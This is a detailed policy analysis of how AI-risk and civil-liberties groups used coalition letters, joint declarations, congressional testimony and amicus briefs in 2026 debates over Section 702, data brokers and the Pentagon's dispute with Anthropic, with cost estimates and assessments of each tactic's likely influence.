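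Calling the June coalition "bipartisan" overstates its political range. Seven of its 78 signers are Indivisible, a progressive network, or its local chapters. On the other side are the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Utah; the Consumer Choice Center, which favors free markets; and perhaps two or three more. Americans for Prosperity, the conservative group that had endorsed the Government Surveillance Reform Act in March, did not sign. "Bipartisan" fits the three reform bills much better, since Republicans sponsored or co-sponsored all of them.

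Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Encode signed the June letter, but their absence is weak evidence that they disliked its longer list of requests or had lost interest after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon left the news. Only 54 of the 133 March signers signed again. Amnesty International USA, Public Knowledge and MoveOn also dropped out, and none of them had an obvious reason to object to a warrant rule. EFF signed in June but not in March. Groups miss letters because somebody is on vacation or the email arrives on a bad day.

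### One reform or four

In March the coalition asked only for an end to the data broker loophole, and gave AI as the main reason for acting now.

In June the coalition asked for this and three other reforms. One was the warrant rule. Another would narrow the definition of the companies that must assist with surveillance, which Congress widened in 2024. Congress wanted to reach one type of company, but the type was classified, so it wrote the definition broadly enough to hide which one it meant. According to the June signers, the government can now demand help from a huge range of ordinary businesses. Senator Mark Warner admitted the problem at the time and promised to fix it, but Congress has not done so. The last reform would give a bigger role to the outside lawyers who argue for privacy before the surveillance court. The Senate passed a version of it in 2020 by 77 to 19.

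A frontier-risk group that signs a letter with four demands takes on all four positions. It can defend the one on data brokers from its own expertise, but not the two technical ones. Its expertise partly covers the warrant rule, but a group that worries about AI-assisted attacks would need more than an afternoon to decide whether the exceptions for emergencies and cybersecurity are wide enough.

The coalition still has good reason to ask for all four, because leaders could grant one request and drop the rest. A group that signs only the single-issue letters makes it only slightly easier for leaders to do this, because signing the March letter does not commit anyone to accepting a bill without a warrant rule, and The Alliance for Secure AI signed both.

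A single request seems to attract more signers, since 133 groups signed in March and 78 in June. But timing may also have affected the numbers. The March conveners wrote soon after the Pentagon story broke, while the June convener may have had less time to recruit because the law had eleven days left.

Signers who ask Congress to close the data broker loophole should know about a weakness in that request before they visit a congressional office, where it would be embarrassing to hear the objection for the first time. Himes has disputed that there is a data broker loophole directly related to Section 702, and attributes the idea to "misconceptions" about the program. He has a point, because the March coalition concedes in a footnote that closing the loophole would mean amending other statutes, chiefly the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The coalition has a good answer to this procedural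 objection, which is that these statutes share technical definitions with FISA and that Congress considered the same reform during the 2024 renewal.

In its letter, ARI requests the warrant rule and closing the data broker loophole, but leaves out the two technical reforms. That looks like a sensible compromise for a group that works on AI, because both requests concern large collections of Americans' data that a model could search.

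### A place on a long list or a letter of one's own

A frontier-risk group mostly adds to the count on a letter with 133 signers. Congressional staff are unlikely to read the whole list. They will probably look at who sent the letter, find a few groups they know and perhaps check for any from their own state. The Future of Life Institute was more prominent than most signers because the conveners named it near the top of their press release. Encode and The Alliance for Secure AI appear only in the alphabetical list, among organizations that work on issues ranging from consumer debt to nuclear waste.

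Staff can see every name at once on a list of 14. ARI announced the June 18 letter and probably organized it, though neither the letter nor the release says so. Somebody who works on AI certainly shaped the text. The June 1 coalition mentioned AI in a few sentences of a long letter about surveillance law. The June 18 signers raised AI in the second paragraph and returned to it throughout, citing a law review article on mass data analysis and a 2026 study of how language models identify anonymous internet users.

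ARI's co-signers are mostly from the existing coalition. Nine of the other 13 had signed in March, including Demand Progress, EPIC and the Brennan Center, or ten if Restore The Fourth's advocacy arm is counted with its parent. So ARI did not have to build a new coalition, and the existing one evidently did not see the letter as competition. But ARI also brought in few new groups, mainly TechEquity Action and the National Action Network, a civil rights organization.

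Organizing a letter takes far more work than signing one. Someone has to draft it, find the sources, persuade each group, track edits and prepare versions for both chambers. With 14 groups, that might take 40 to 80 hours, or roughly $3,700 to $7,400 at the same salaries, a small fraction of the $800,000 a year estimated for a full campaign. Most frontier-risk groups could afford one or two such letters a year if they had the contacts, which are harder to get than the money for a group that has never worked on surveillance.

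The convener also gets the blame for mistakes. One footnote in ARI's letter cites the government's surveillance statistics for 2025 but gives a web address that refers to the 2021 edition. More seriously, the letter was late. A footnote shows that the drafters were consulting sources by June 4, the day before the Senate voted down the renewal, but the letter went out two weeks later, after the law had lapsed. It still calls the June 12 expiration an "opportunity". The delay mattered less than it might have, because Congress still had to write a new law. The recipients were well chosen, since the House version went to the senior members of the judiciary and intelligence committees, who negotiate the details. The larger coalitions had written to party leaders.

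A group with expertise in AI uses its knowledge better by writing a short letter of this kind than by adding its name to a long list of signatories. Writing one makes the most sense when the group can explain something the coalition has not, such as how agencies could reidentify people in a mixed dataset after buying it. Otherwise, the group can sign someone else's letter and save 50 hours.

### The letters of November

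Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) names only four of the 26 groups that joined its November 12 letter about the defense bill: the ACLU, the Brennan Center, Color Of Change and the Leadership Conference. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* adds EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology. None of these six is a frontier-risk group. One could be among the other 20 signers, but Demand Progress did not advertise one, though it had in March.

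A group that works on AI would have good reason to hesitate before signing. The November coalition warned that AI makes it cheaper to compile data on Americans, but its request was procedural. It asked Congress to debate surveillance openly and keep it out of must-pass bills. AI groups sometimes want to put their own proposals into the defense bill, because few other bills are sure to become law. A group that signs in November may have to explain next year why its own amendment belongs there. It could reply that a testing requirement is less controversial than warrantless surveillance, but opponents of the requirement would disagree.

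Another coalition, of 80 groups, wrote that month to Democratic leaders only. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that the letter set out a much broader agenda for the new Congress, including rules on location data, limits on spying by agencies like ICE and a ban on buying data from brokers. The signers wrote that civil liberties "cannot depend on who occupies the White House". Still, a group that needs access to Republicans may have reason not to sign, even if it likes the text, because the letter is addressed to one party.

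### Whether such letters change anything

Direct evidence of the letter's effect is hard to find in the events of 2026. On March 19 Demand Progress expected a House vote within days, but the House did not vote until mid-April. No evidence connects the delay to the letter, and Republican opposition explains it well enough.

Members of Congress adopted the coalition's requests in a letter of their own. Common Dreams' *'This Fight Is Nowhere Near Over,' Privacy Advocates Warn* (2026) reports that the chairs of the Asian Pacific American, Hispanic and Progressive caucuses led a letter to party leaders on April 14. The text, posted by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, asks for a warrant rule and an end to the data broker loophole. The coalition and these members agreed, but reformers in Congress had wanted both things long before March. At most, the coalition's letter helped put the data broker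 loophole near the top of the list.

Political scientists have studied the effect of coalitions more systematically, though none of the four studies below tested what happens when one more group signs a letter. All four compare cases that differ in ways other than the coalition. A popular bill tends to attract more supporters and also to do better in Congress, so a correlation between support and success can overstate the supporters' influence.

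The most relevant study is Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020), which examines why congressional committees take up some bills and ignore the rest. Lorenz collected the positions that organizations had taken on several thousand bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and measured how many groups supported each bill, how much they gave in campaign contributions, and how varied their industries and causes were. Committees were more likely to consider bills with more varied supporters. The number of supporters and the size of their contributions made no clear difference.

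If that holds for letters, a new signer matters only when it represents an interest that the others do not. The first frontier-risk group to sign in March arguably did, because the list was otherwise short of people who worry about AI for reasons other than civil rights. The third added much less, and an association of gun owners or small businesses would probably have added more than either. Committee attention could also help only so much in 2026, because the reformers already had three bills and powerful sponsors, but House leaders would not allow a floor vote.

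*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined lobbying coalitions on 50 policy issues in five Western European countries. On issues that attracted a lot of attention, coalitions that united different types of groups, such as businesses and nonprofits, were more likely to get what they wanted. On quieter issues, variety was no advantage and may even have been a drawback, perhaps because unlikely allies have to spend so much effort agreeing with each other.

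Section 702 was clearly a prominent issue in 2026, so Junk's result is mildly encouraging for a broad coalition. It is less encouraging for a frontier-risk group, which would add another nonprofit to a list of nonprofits. A cloud company that has to carry out Section 702 orders would add the kind of variety she measured. Junk also studied groups that were working together, which usually involves more than filling in a sign-on form.

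*Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (Nelson and Yackee 2012) did find that larger coalitions had more influence on new federal regulations, and so did coalitions whose members agreed on what they wanted. It combined a survey of groups that had lobbied federal agencies about the regulations with an analysis of the regulations themselves. This is the best evidence for simply adding names. But an agency that proposes a regulation has to consider public comments and respond to the significant ones, while a congressional leader can ignore a letter. A fifteenth signer would make ARI's letter 7 percent larger, while a 134th would make the March letter less than 1 percent larger. If each extra name has any effect, it is probably much too small to notice on a list that long. The result would apply more directly if an agency ever proposed rules on how it uses AI to analyze purchased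 data.

*Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, 2019) examines "Dear Colleague" letters, in which members of Congress ask one another to support a bill and often mention groups that endorse it. It reports that these endorsements were associated with more cosponsors, especially when the groups were well connected to other interest groups. The ACLU is much better connected to such groups than Encode is.

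This result can also be read more hopefully, because a member who writes to colleagues can mention different endorsements to different readers. A Republican who is wary of the ACLU but worried about AI might pay attention to an endorsement from The Alliance for Secure AI. But a signature on a general letter about Section 702 does not clearly give a bill's sponsors an endorsement they can use. A frontier-risk group that wants to be quoted could endorse a particular bill by name, as fourteen organizations did for the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Its staff would first have to read the whole bill, including the parts unrelated to AI, which might take a day or two.

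## Joint declarations and letters signed by named people

A group that signs a coalition letter usually gets a nearly finished text and a deadline. Joint statements often aren't tied to an upcoming vote, so the organizers can spend months on the wording and let other groups help write it. The text usually sets out principles that people can share even if they would disagree about a particular bill. Many joint statements also accept individual signatures, so a director or staff member can sign without binding an employer.

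The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute released on March 4, 2026, is the broadest recent example. A day later, 35 people from defense, technology and civil liberties sent Congress a much narrower letter about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Unlike the declaration, the letter mentions surveillance.

### The New Orleans meeting

About 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans from January 26 to 28, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders sitting next to union representatives, and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president next to Trump supporters. Participants said Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had invited them. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but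 not reveal who said it. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen corporate interests take over similar meetings.

Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition wrote its declaration over several workshops before ratifying it in New Orleans, and finalized it afterward. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend the meeting but helped with the drafting, after months of conversations with Tegmark. So a group that wants its own clause in such a text should talk to the organizers well before the main meeting.

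The least popular position in the Declaration had the support of 94 percent of the attendees, so only about five people didn't support it. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but Tegmark chose the group, and the figure leaves out any proposals that the participants dropped.

Organizing a statement like this is expensive. If travel, rooms and meals came to $2,000 a person, the New Orleans meeting cost about $180,000, on top of the earlier workshops and a national poll. The Future of Life Institute, which has more than 35 staff and up to $8 million for a related advertising campaign, can afford that, but Encode probably could not. Signing the finished text takes a group only a few hours, mostly to read the 33 principles and decide whether it can accept all of them.

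### What the Declaration covers

The one-sentence principle on liberty rules out AI that curtails individual liberty, free speech, religious practice or association. Another principle would give people the right to see, correct and delete their personal data, including from AI training sets and "derived inferences". These are conclusions that a system draws from the data, such as the names that the AI agents in the Swiss experiment attached to location traces. A right to delete them would be a serious protection if it covered government agencies, but the clause does not specify whether it does. People can also hardly ask an agency to delete a file they don't know exists. A third principle, on psychological privacy, protects the "users" of AI, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of companies.

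None of the 33 principles mentions surveillance, the police, intelligence agencies or data brokers. This is odd, since the institute already condemns "Orwellian surveillance" in its platform. Timing may explain part of the omission, because the New Orleans meeting took place a month before Anthropic's chief executive refused the Pentagon's terms. But the institute published the Declaration six days after that refusal, and Hardin's press release, which calls the Declaration a "Statement of Shared Principles on AI", does not mention surveillance either. The version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on the website in early December still has no clause on surveillance.

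The demands on frontier risk are much more specific. The signers want superintelligence prohibited until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. They also want off-switches, a ban on systems that replicate themselves or resist shutdown, independent review of highly autonomous systems before development starts, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. A teachers' union and evangelical leaders signed these demands along with the clauses on children and families, which are closer to their usual work.

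Rights organizations gain less from signing, because the principles closest to their work are the vaguest. They would also have to endorse a prohibition on superintelligence, a subject a privacy lawyer may know little about. The four-part Section 702 letter poses the reverse problem for AI specialists, who may know just as little about the surveillance court.

### Who signed it

By early December, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed. The first four names on the website are Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher; Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Signers that work on frontier AI risk include Encode, The Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI.

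The first few dozen names matter more than the total. By April, the list of signers published with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) had grown to include a travel agency, a sports photography site and several organizations that appear twice, and one individual signer is in seventh grade.

The ACLU, EFF, EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology are not on the April list of organizations. They may have objected to something, or nobody may have asked them. Common Cause, Public Citizen and Demand Progress's sister charity signed, as did the legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, as an individual. The Declaration's signers therefore include some people who work on surveillance, but few of the organizations that lead the Section 702 campaign.

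The published summary of the institute's poll of 1,004 likely voters gives no separate result for the Declaration's liberty or data rights principles. Voters preferred the Declaration's general approach to a lightly regulated one by 80 percent to 10, but the first option combined human control, child safety, strong privacy rights and corporate accountability, so a voter who cared only about children would have chosen it.

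### The March 5 letter

While the Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, 35 people signed a letter to the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees (Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, 2026). They argued that the label exists to keep out foreign adversaries, and that using it on an American company for refusing to drop its safeguards set a dangerous precedent. They also asked Congress for "clear statutory policy" on AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, including limits, oversight and accountability. They thought Congress should settle these questions rather than leave them to a contract dispute.

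Brad Carson signed as president of ARI and former under secretary of the Army. Other signers included Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology; two staff members of R Street, a free-market think tank; and Sean Vitka of Demand Progress. Eight signers were retired generals and admirals.

One of the eight was Michael Hayden, a former CIA director who had earlier run the National Security Agency. Under him, the NSA began collecting some Americans' communications without warrants after the September 11 attacks. Vitka campaigns against such surveillance. The two men could sign the same letter partly because it doesn't define "mass domestic surveillance", the point that had divided the Pentagon and Anthropic. The signers mention "loopholes" that Congress should close but don't identify any.

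The letter still suited ARI well. ARI already works on national security, Carson has the right background, and a committee aide can read 35 names in a minute. The letter also required ARI to take one company's side against the administration, which a general statement on surveillance would not have.

The letter did not stop the Pentagon. That evening, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the department had formally told Congress of its decision.

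### Signing with limits

Three names on the March 5 letter have an asterisk: Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, and Greg Lukianoff, the president of the free speech group FIRE. According to a note, they signed as individuals and their affiliations are listed only for identification, so their employers are not endorsing the letter. Signing this way helps when a think tank's fellows disagree with one another or a group's board cannot meet in time.

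Without the asterisk, readers will assume that an executive who signs with a title speaks for the organization. Protect Democracy, a group that works against authoritarianism, describes itself as a signatory in *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026), although the letter lists only the name and title of its executive director, Ian Bassin. Most readers would likewise take Carson's signature as ARI's. If ARI had not wanted to be associated with the letter, Carson should have asked for an asterisk.

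The Declaration lists organizations and individuals separately. Justin Bullock of ARI and several people from the Center for AI Safety signed as individuals, but neither ARI nor the Center is on the list of organizations. These signatories' employers appear beside their names without any disclaimer, so a casual reader may still count both organizations as supporters.

Such mistakes happen to much larger organizations. Nguyen's article at first named the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labor unions, as a signer. The Future of Life Institute had supplied that information and later corrected the signer's name to the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate entity.

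Organizations that sign in their own name can publish reservations. Project Liberty Institute added a short paragraph under its name on the Declaration, saying that it strongly supports the overall vision but thinks the provisions on liability and competition need more work. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a separate statement, in which it supports "the spirit" of the principles and adds eight labor policies, including stronger bargaining rights.

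In the version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dated from the meeting, signers only "agree with the spirit" of the principles, and the institute alone signs the preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" humans. The website omits both the words "agree with the spirit" and the institute's name under the preamble, so anyone who signs there appears to accept every word. A careful group should therefore write its own reservation and ask the organizers to print it.

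A frontier-risk group could handle the awkward part of the surveillance debate by adding one sentence to its signature, saying that it opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance of a country's own people and takes no position on foreign intelligence. This works better on a statement of principles than on a letter about Section 702, where the convener is trying to present Congress with one request.

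### The employees' letter

Google and OpenAI employees signed as individuals because they were writing to their own employers. In late February, they urged the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organizers said they were unaffiliated with any AI company or political group, and that they checked that signers were real employees but let them stay anonymous. About half of the first 450 signers withheld their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By March 10, nearly 900 had signed, and some of the employees had also filed a court brief.

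An advocacy group would gain nothing by signing anonymously, because it has little to offer besides its name. Employees can sign anonymously and still worry their managers, because they can quit. Nolan reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal.

The letter did not prevent that deal, and Google's negotiations continued. In April, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked the chief executive to refuse all classified military work (Bloomberg News' *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026)). They had some reason for hope, because similar protests in 2018 contributed to Google's decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. But Amazon and Microsoft took over that work. The February organizers seem to have learned from this, since they asked employees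 of two competing companies to stand together.

A frontier-risk group should mostly stay out of such a letter. Its signature would add nothing, and the letter was credible partly because its organizers were independent. The group can do more by giving employees technical advice or helping them find a lawyer.

### Broad words and precise ones

Almost anyone can agree that AI must not curtail liberty. Rep. Jim Himes, for example, could sign that principle and still vote to renew Section 702, so a rights organization can learn very little from a signature about what the signer will do next.

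The objection that such statements commit nobody to anything is weaker for other parts of the Declaration. An AI company will not easily endorse a ban on superintelligence or prison for its executives, although Suleyman's signature suggests that even these clauses leave some room for interpretation.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 100 AI researchers and executives at Asilomar, in California, to agree on 23 principles, including one on liberty and another on people's control over their data. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among the supporters. The principles evidently did little to restrain former colleagues of Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders. He now complains that they run large corporations that are racing to build artificial general intelligence and putting shareholders before safety.

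Weingarten reasonably argues that a coalition has to start somewhere. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers, but that several unions, religious groups and allies from the other party could make them nervous. A general statement also saves time later, because a board that has approved a principle on data rights can let its staff sign a letter about data brokers without restarting the discussion. Both benefits depend on somebody following up with a specific request.

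Signing a joint declaration is easier than acting on it together. Humans First, which is on the Declaration's list and grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, held a meeting in New York in March to unite left and right. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group gave up on this a month later and became a conservative organization. Its new leader, Amy Kremer, said that the two sides work in completely different ways. In May, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed the group's letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The letter's request is much more precise than the Declaration's call for independent oversight, but its signers all came from one side.

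The table compares several texts by how far each allows agencies to keep buying data and analyzing it with AI. One is a June 2026 defense bill amendment on file with the House Rules Committee.

| Text | What it contains on surveillance | Room left for buying data |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | AI must not curtail liberty | Almost unlimited |
| March 5 letter | A request that Congress set rules for AI in domestic surveillance | Depends on the rules |
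| Employees' letter | A request that companies refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance | Depends on whether purchases count as surveillance |
| House amendment | No Pentagon money for AI surveillance that would require a warrant | Considerable, since agencies argue that purchases require none |
| March 19 coalition letter | A request to close the data broker loophole before renewing Section 702 | Very little |

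The amendment is written in legislative language, but its warrant clause could still let the Pentagon do what Anthropic objected to. Precise wording helps only if the drafters know what is in dispute. The March 19 conveners knew what was in dispute after years of work on data purchases.

The Future of Life Institute could probably have been more precise with little downside. A principle against governments using AI to build profiles of their own citizens from purchased data would not name a statute, and libertarians and progressives already agree on this. It is unclear whether it would have won 94 percent in New Orleans. The institute could still publish a supplement, as the AFL-CIO Tech Institute did, and ask a rights organization to help write it.

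### What Congress did next

The March 5 signers got some of what they wanted. On March 23 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, began investigating both the action against Anthropic and OpenAI's contract (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk*, 2026). In June the committee added the AI Guardrails Act to its version of the defense bill. The act would bar the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans and require a human decision before autonomous weapons kill (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin wrote the act but voted against the defense bill because of its cost and the war in Iran.

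It is unclear how much the letter contributed. The signers had written to the leaders of the relevant committee, but the Anthropic dispute was widely reported, and senators would likely have noticed it without the letter.

The act is also a long way from becoming law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, 219 to 206, after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version. The bill was still unfinished at the start of December and may also renew Section 702, so Congress could restore warrantless collection and restrict the use of AI to spy on Americans in the same vote.

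Warren wrote to AI companies again in July, warning that the Pentagon could use their technology more or less freely as long as it could plausibly argue that its conduct was lawful. A footnote in the letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cites a post about OpenAI's amended contract by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which also signed the Declaration. The group had published the post on March 3, the day before the Declaration came out. The citation is better evidence of the group's influence than its place on a list of 313 organizations, and the post probably took one lawyer a day or two to write.

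## Expert testimony and court briefs

Warren found the lawyers' post on OpenAI's contract outside any hearing or lawsuit. Outside groups can also use formal channels, such as testimony to Congress and court briefs, which suit a group that knows more about AI than about surveillance law. Rights organizations used these channels repeatedly in 2026. No frontier-risk group appears to have filed or joined a brief in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, the year's main court case on AI and surveillance.

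### Witnesses and written statements

A witness at a congressional hearing needs an invitation. The committee's majority picks most of the witnesses and the minority usually gets one, so staff tend to invite people they know or have read. The witness sends written testimony a day or two ahead, summarizes it aloud in about five minutes and answers questions, some of which may arrive in writing weeks later. A group without an invitation can submit a statement for the hearing record. This is much easier, but nobody has to read the statement and the group can't answer questions about it.

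Under tax law, a charity that testifies at a committee's written request does not have to count the work toward its lobbying limit, but if it volunteers a statement urging Congress to pass a bill, that work counts.

EFF's June statement on government AI shows that testimony can go well beyond a committee's topic. The House subcommittee's subject was the security of critical infrastructure, but Guariglia spent about half of his 12 pages on surveillance and government secrecy. He gave the example of a language model that infers someone's ties to a mosque from their visits to the mosque's website, their reactions to its posts and the location of their phone during services. He also warned that officials may approve an AI system's conclusions without checking them, and that secrecy hides the mistakes.

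Guariglia asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act and reform Section 702. He considered the act especially important because the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is creating a marketplace where intelligence agencies can buy personal data. He also wanted the government to disclose the software flaws it finds instead of saving them for spying. The National Security Agency once kept a flaw called EternalBlue to itself, and hostile governments and criminals later exploited it.

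A group worried about AI-assisted attacks could agree with nearly all of Guariglia's testimony to Congress. But Guariglia also said that limits on which models companies may release are "neither appropriate nor necessary". The Future of Life Institute, which wants a pause on frontier AI experiments, could not have signed that. A frontier-risk group that agrees with EFF on surveillance should therefore submit its own statement.

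### Briefs and declarations

An amicus brief gives judges legal arguments or background that the parties may have left out. Groups can share one brief or file separately. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard half of Anthropic's case, encourages sharing by requiring a lawyer who files separately to certify that a separate brief is necessary. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), lawyers from the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology explained that nobody else was covering the dangers of AI surveillance in the same way.

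They also had to disclose whether anyone else had paid for the brief, and nobody had. A frontier-risk group that pays for a rights organization's brief can expect to be named in a footnote.

Unlike a brief, a technical declaration is evidence. An expert signs it under penalty of perjury, one of the parties files it, and the other side may get to question the expert. Anthropic attached declarations from five of its own staff to its first motion. One was Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and the D.C. Circuit later relied on him to describe how training shapes Claude. An outside specialist could provide a declaration for a rights organization that sues over data purchases.

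The table gives rough estimates of the work involved, at the same salaries as before.

| Form | Expertise needed | Staff time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement for the record | Knowledge of the subject | 15 to 30 hours | $1,400 to $2,800 |
| Invited testimony | The same, and someone who can answer hostile questions | 40 to 80 hours | $3,700 to $7,400 |
| Joining a shared brief | Enough law to judge the draft | 5 to 15 hours | $450 to $1,400 |
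| Writing a separate brief | A lawyer who knows the court, and usually a subject expert | 100 to 200 hours | $9,000 to $19,000 |
| Technical declaration | A named expert with relevant research | 40 to 100 hours | $3,700 to $9,300 |

A separate brief could cost several times more if a law firm charged its normal rates, though firms often do such work for free. A brief can also cost less than the table suggests. Tim Hwang, the general counsel of the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote a brief of about 3,500 words with help from one research fellow. He filed it less than an hour and a half after Anthropic's emergency motion reached the D.C. Circuit's docket, so he must have started work before the motion was filed.

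Groups that were ready in time had little trouble getting their briefs accepted. In California, where Anthropic had also sued, the judge approved the first five requests and let later groups file without asking, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026). But the later groups had to file by March 13, four days after the suit began. The D.C. Circuit rejected only a one-page brief from an individual and a late one from an obscure association, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

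### The briefs in Anthropic's case

Anthropic's supporters gave the courts quite different reasons to object to the supply-chain label.

The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief about surveillance itself. They described the data that agencies collect and buy, explained how AI tools could turn it into profiles of individuals, and argued that existing law does not protect people from this. They also argued that the First Amendment protects what Anthropic said because it was about a matter of great public concern. Seven lawyers signed the brief, which was 6,496 words long. The limit at the main stage of an appeal, where they filed it, is normally 6,500.

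The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF, the Cato Institute and two other groups filed a joint brief on free speech in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They argued that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for disagreeing with it and, more ambitiously, that Claude's output expresses Anthropic's own choices, so forcing the company to change that output is compelled speech (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon*, 2026). One law firm, Perkins Coie, represented all five groups (FIRE, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). A libertarian think tank and a digital rights group could share a brief because neither had to accept the other's views on anything else.

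Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in their personal capacities. Nicole Schneidman, a lawyer at Protect Democracy, appeared for them on the day Anthropic sued. The employees wrote that the best current systems cannot safely choose targets for lethal weapons on their own and should not be available for domestic mass surveillance. They also warned that the punishment would discourage researchers from discussing the risks of AI. Their brief came closest to what a frontier-risk group would have written, and they had an advantage no advocacy group could match because they build competing systems.

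The Foundation for American Innovation limited its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) to procedure. It argued that Congress requires the Pentagon to make certain findings before excluding a supplier, including that no milder measure would work, and that the Pentagon had not shown it made them. It asked the judges to rule in a way that "preserves lawful Pentagon power". A group that needs to keep its Republican contacts could sign a brief like this much more easily than one about retaliation.

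Four rights organizations supported neither side: the Abolitionist Law Center, Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the Tech Justice Law Project. They argued that the Pentagon's existing use of Claude was already illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether a target was lawful. They also accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of jointly committing war crimes. In the Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights, Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take Into Account* (2026), Michael De Dora of Access Now said that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gets to define lawful use for itself. The four organizations filed again in June.

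A group that backs Anthropic to please rights organizations would please only some of them. The ACLU treated the company's restrictions as worth defending, while these four thought the restrictions allowed far too much.

### The missing frontier-risk groups

The Future of Life Institute, Encode, ARI and The Alliance for Secure AI do not appear on the D.C. Circuit briefs. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists the organizations that had joined briefs before it was finalized on April 22, including small ones that the court's opinion shortens to "et al." The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists those that filed later that day. None of the March briefs in California that Lima-Strong and Hendrix describe came from a frontier-risk group either, though one could have joined a later brief there.

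Three organizations that filed or joined briefs work on AI risks among other things, but reducing catastrophic risk from frontier AI is not clearly the main purpose of any of them. Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI systems, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and technology policy, joined the Foundation for American Innovation's brief. The Institute for Security and Technology filed with Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary.

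It is unclear why the frontier-risk groups stayed out. Encode had already filed a brief over OpenAI's restructuring, so it knew how to file one. The deadlines were short, and some groups may not have wanted to support one AI company against the administration. They may also have thought, reasonably, that Anthropic had enough help.

### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process before acting, and applied the supply-chain statute too broadly. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Its lawyers had also backed away from the memo's main claim, that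 Anthropic could still access Claude after delivering it.

Lin canceled the supply-chain label and an order barring defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) welcomed the decision but noted that Lin had not settled whether a company's choices about how its technology may be used are themselves protected speech. FIRE and EFF had wanted a broader ruling on that point.

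The September ruling, by contrast, went against Anthropic. It concerned a separate designation that the Pentagon had issued under another statute. The D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review such designations, upheld it by two to one on September 25. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. On that reasoning, the ACLU's explanation of why the advocacy was important hardly mattered.

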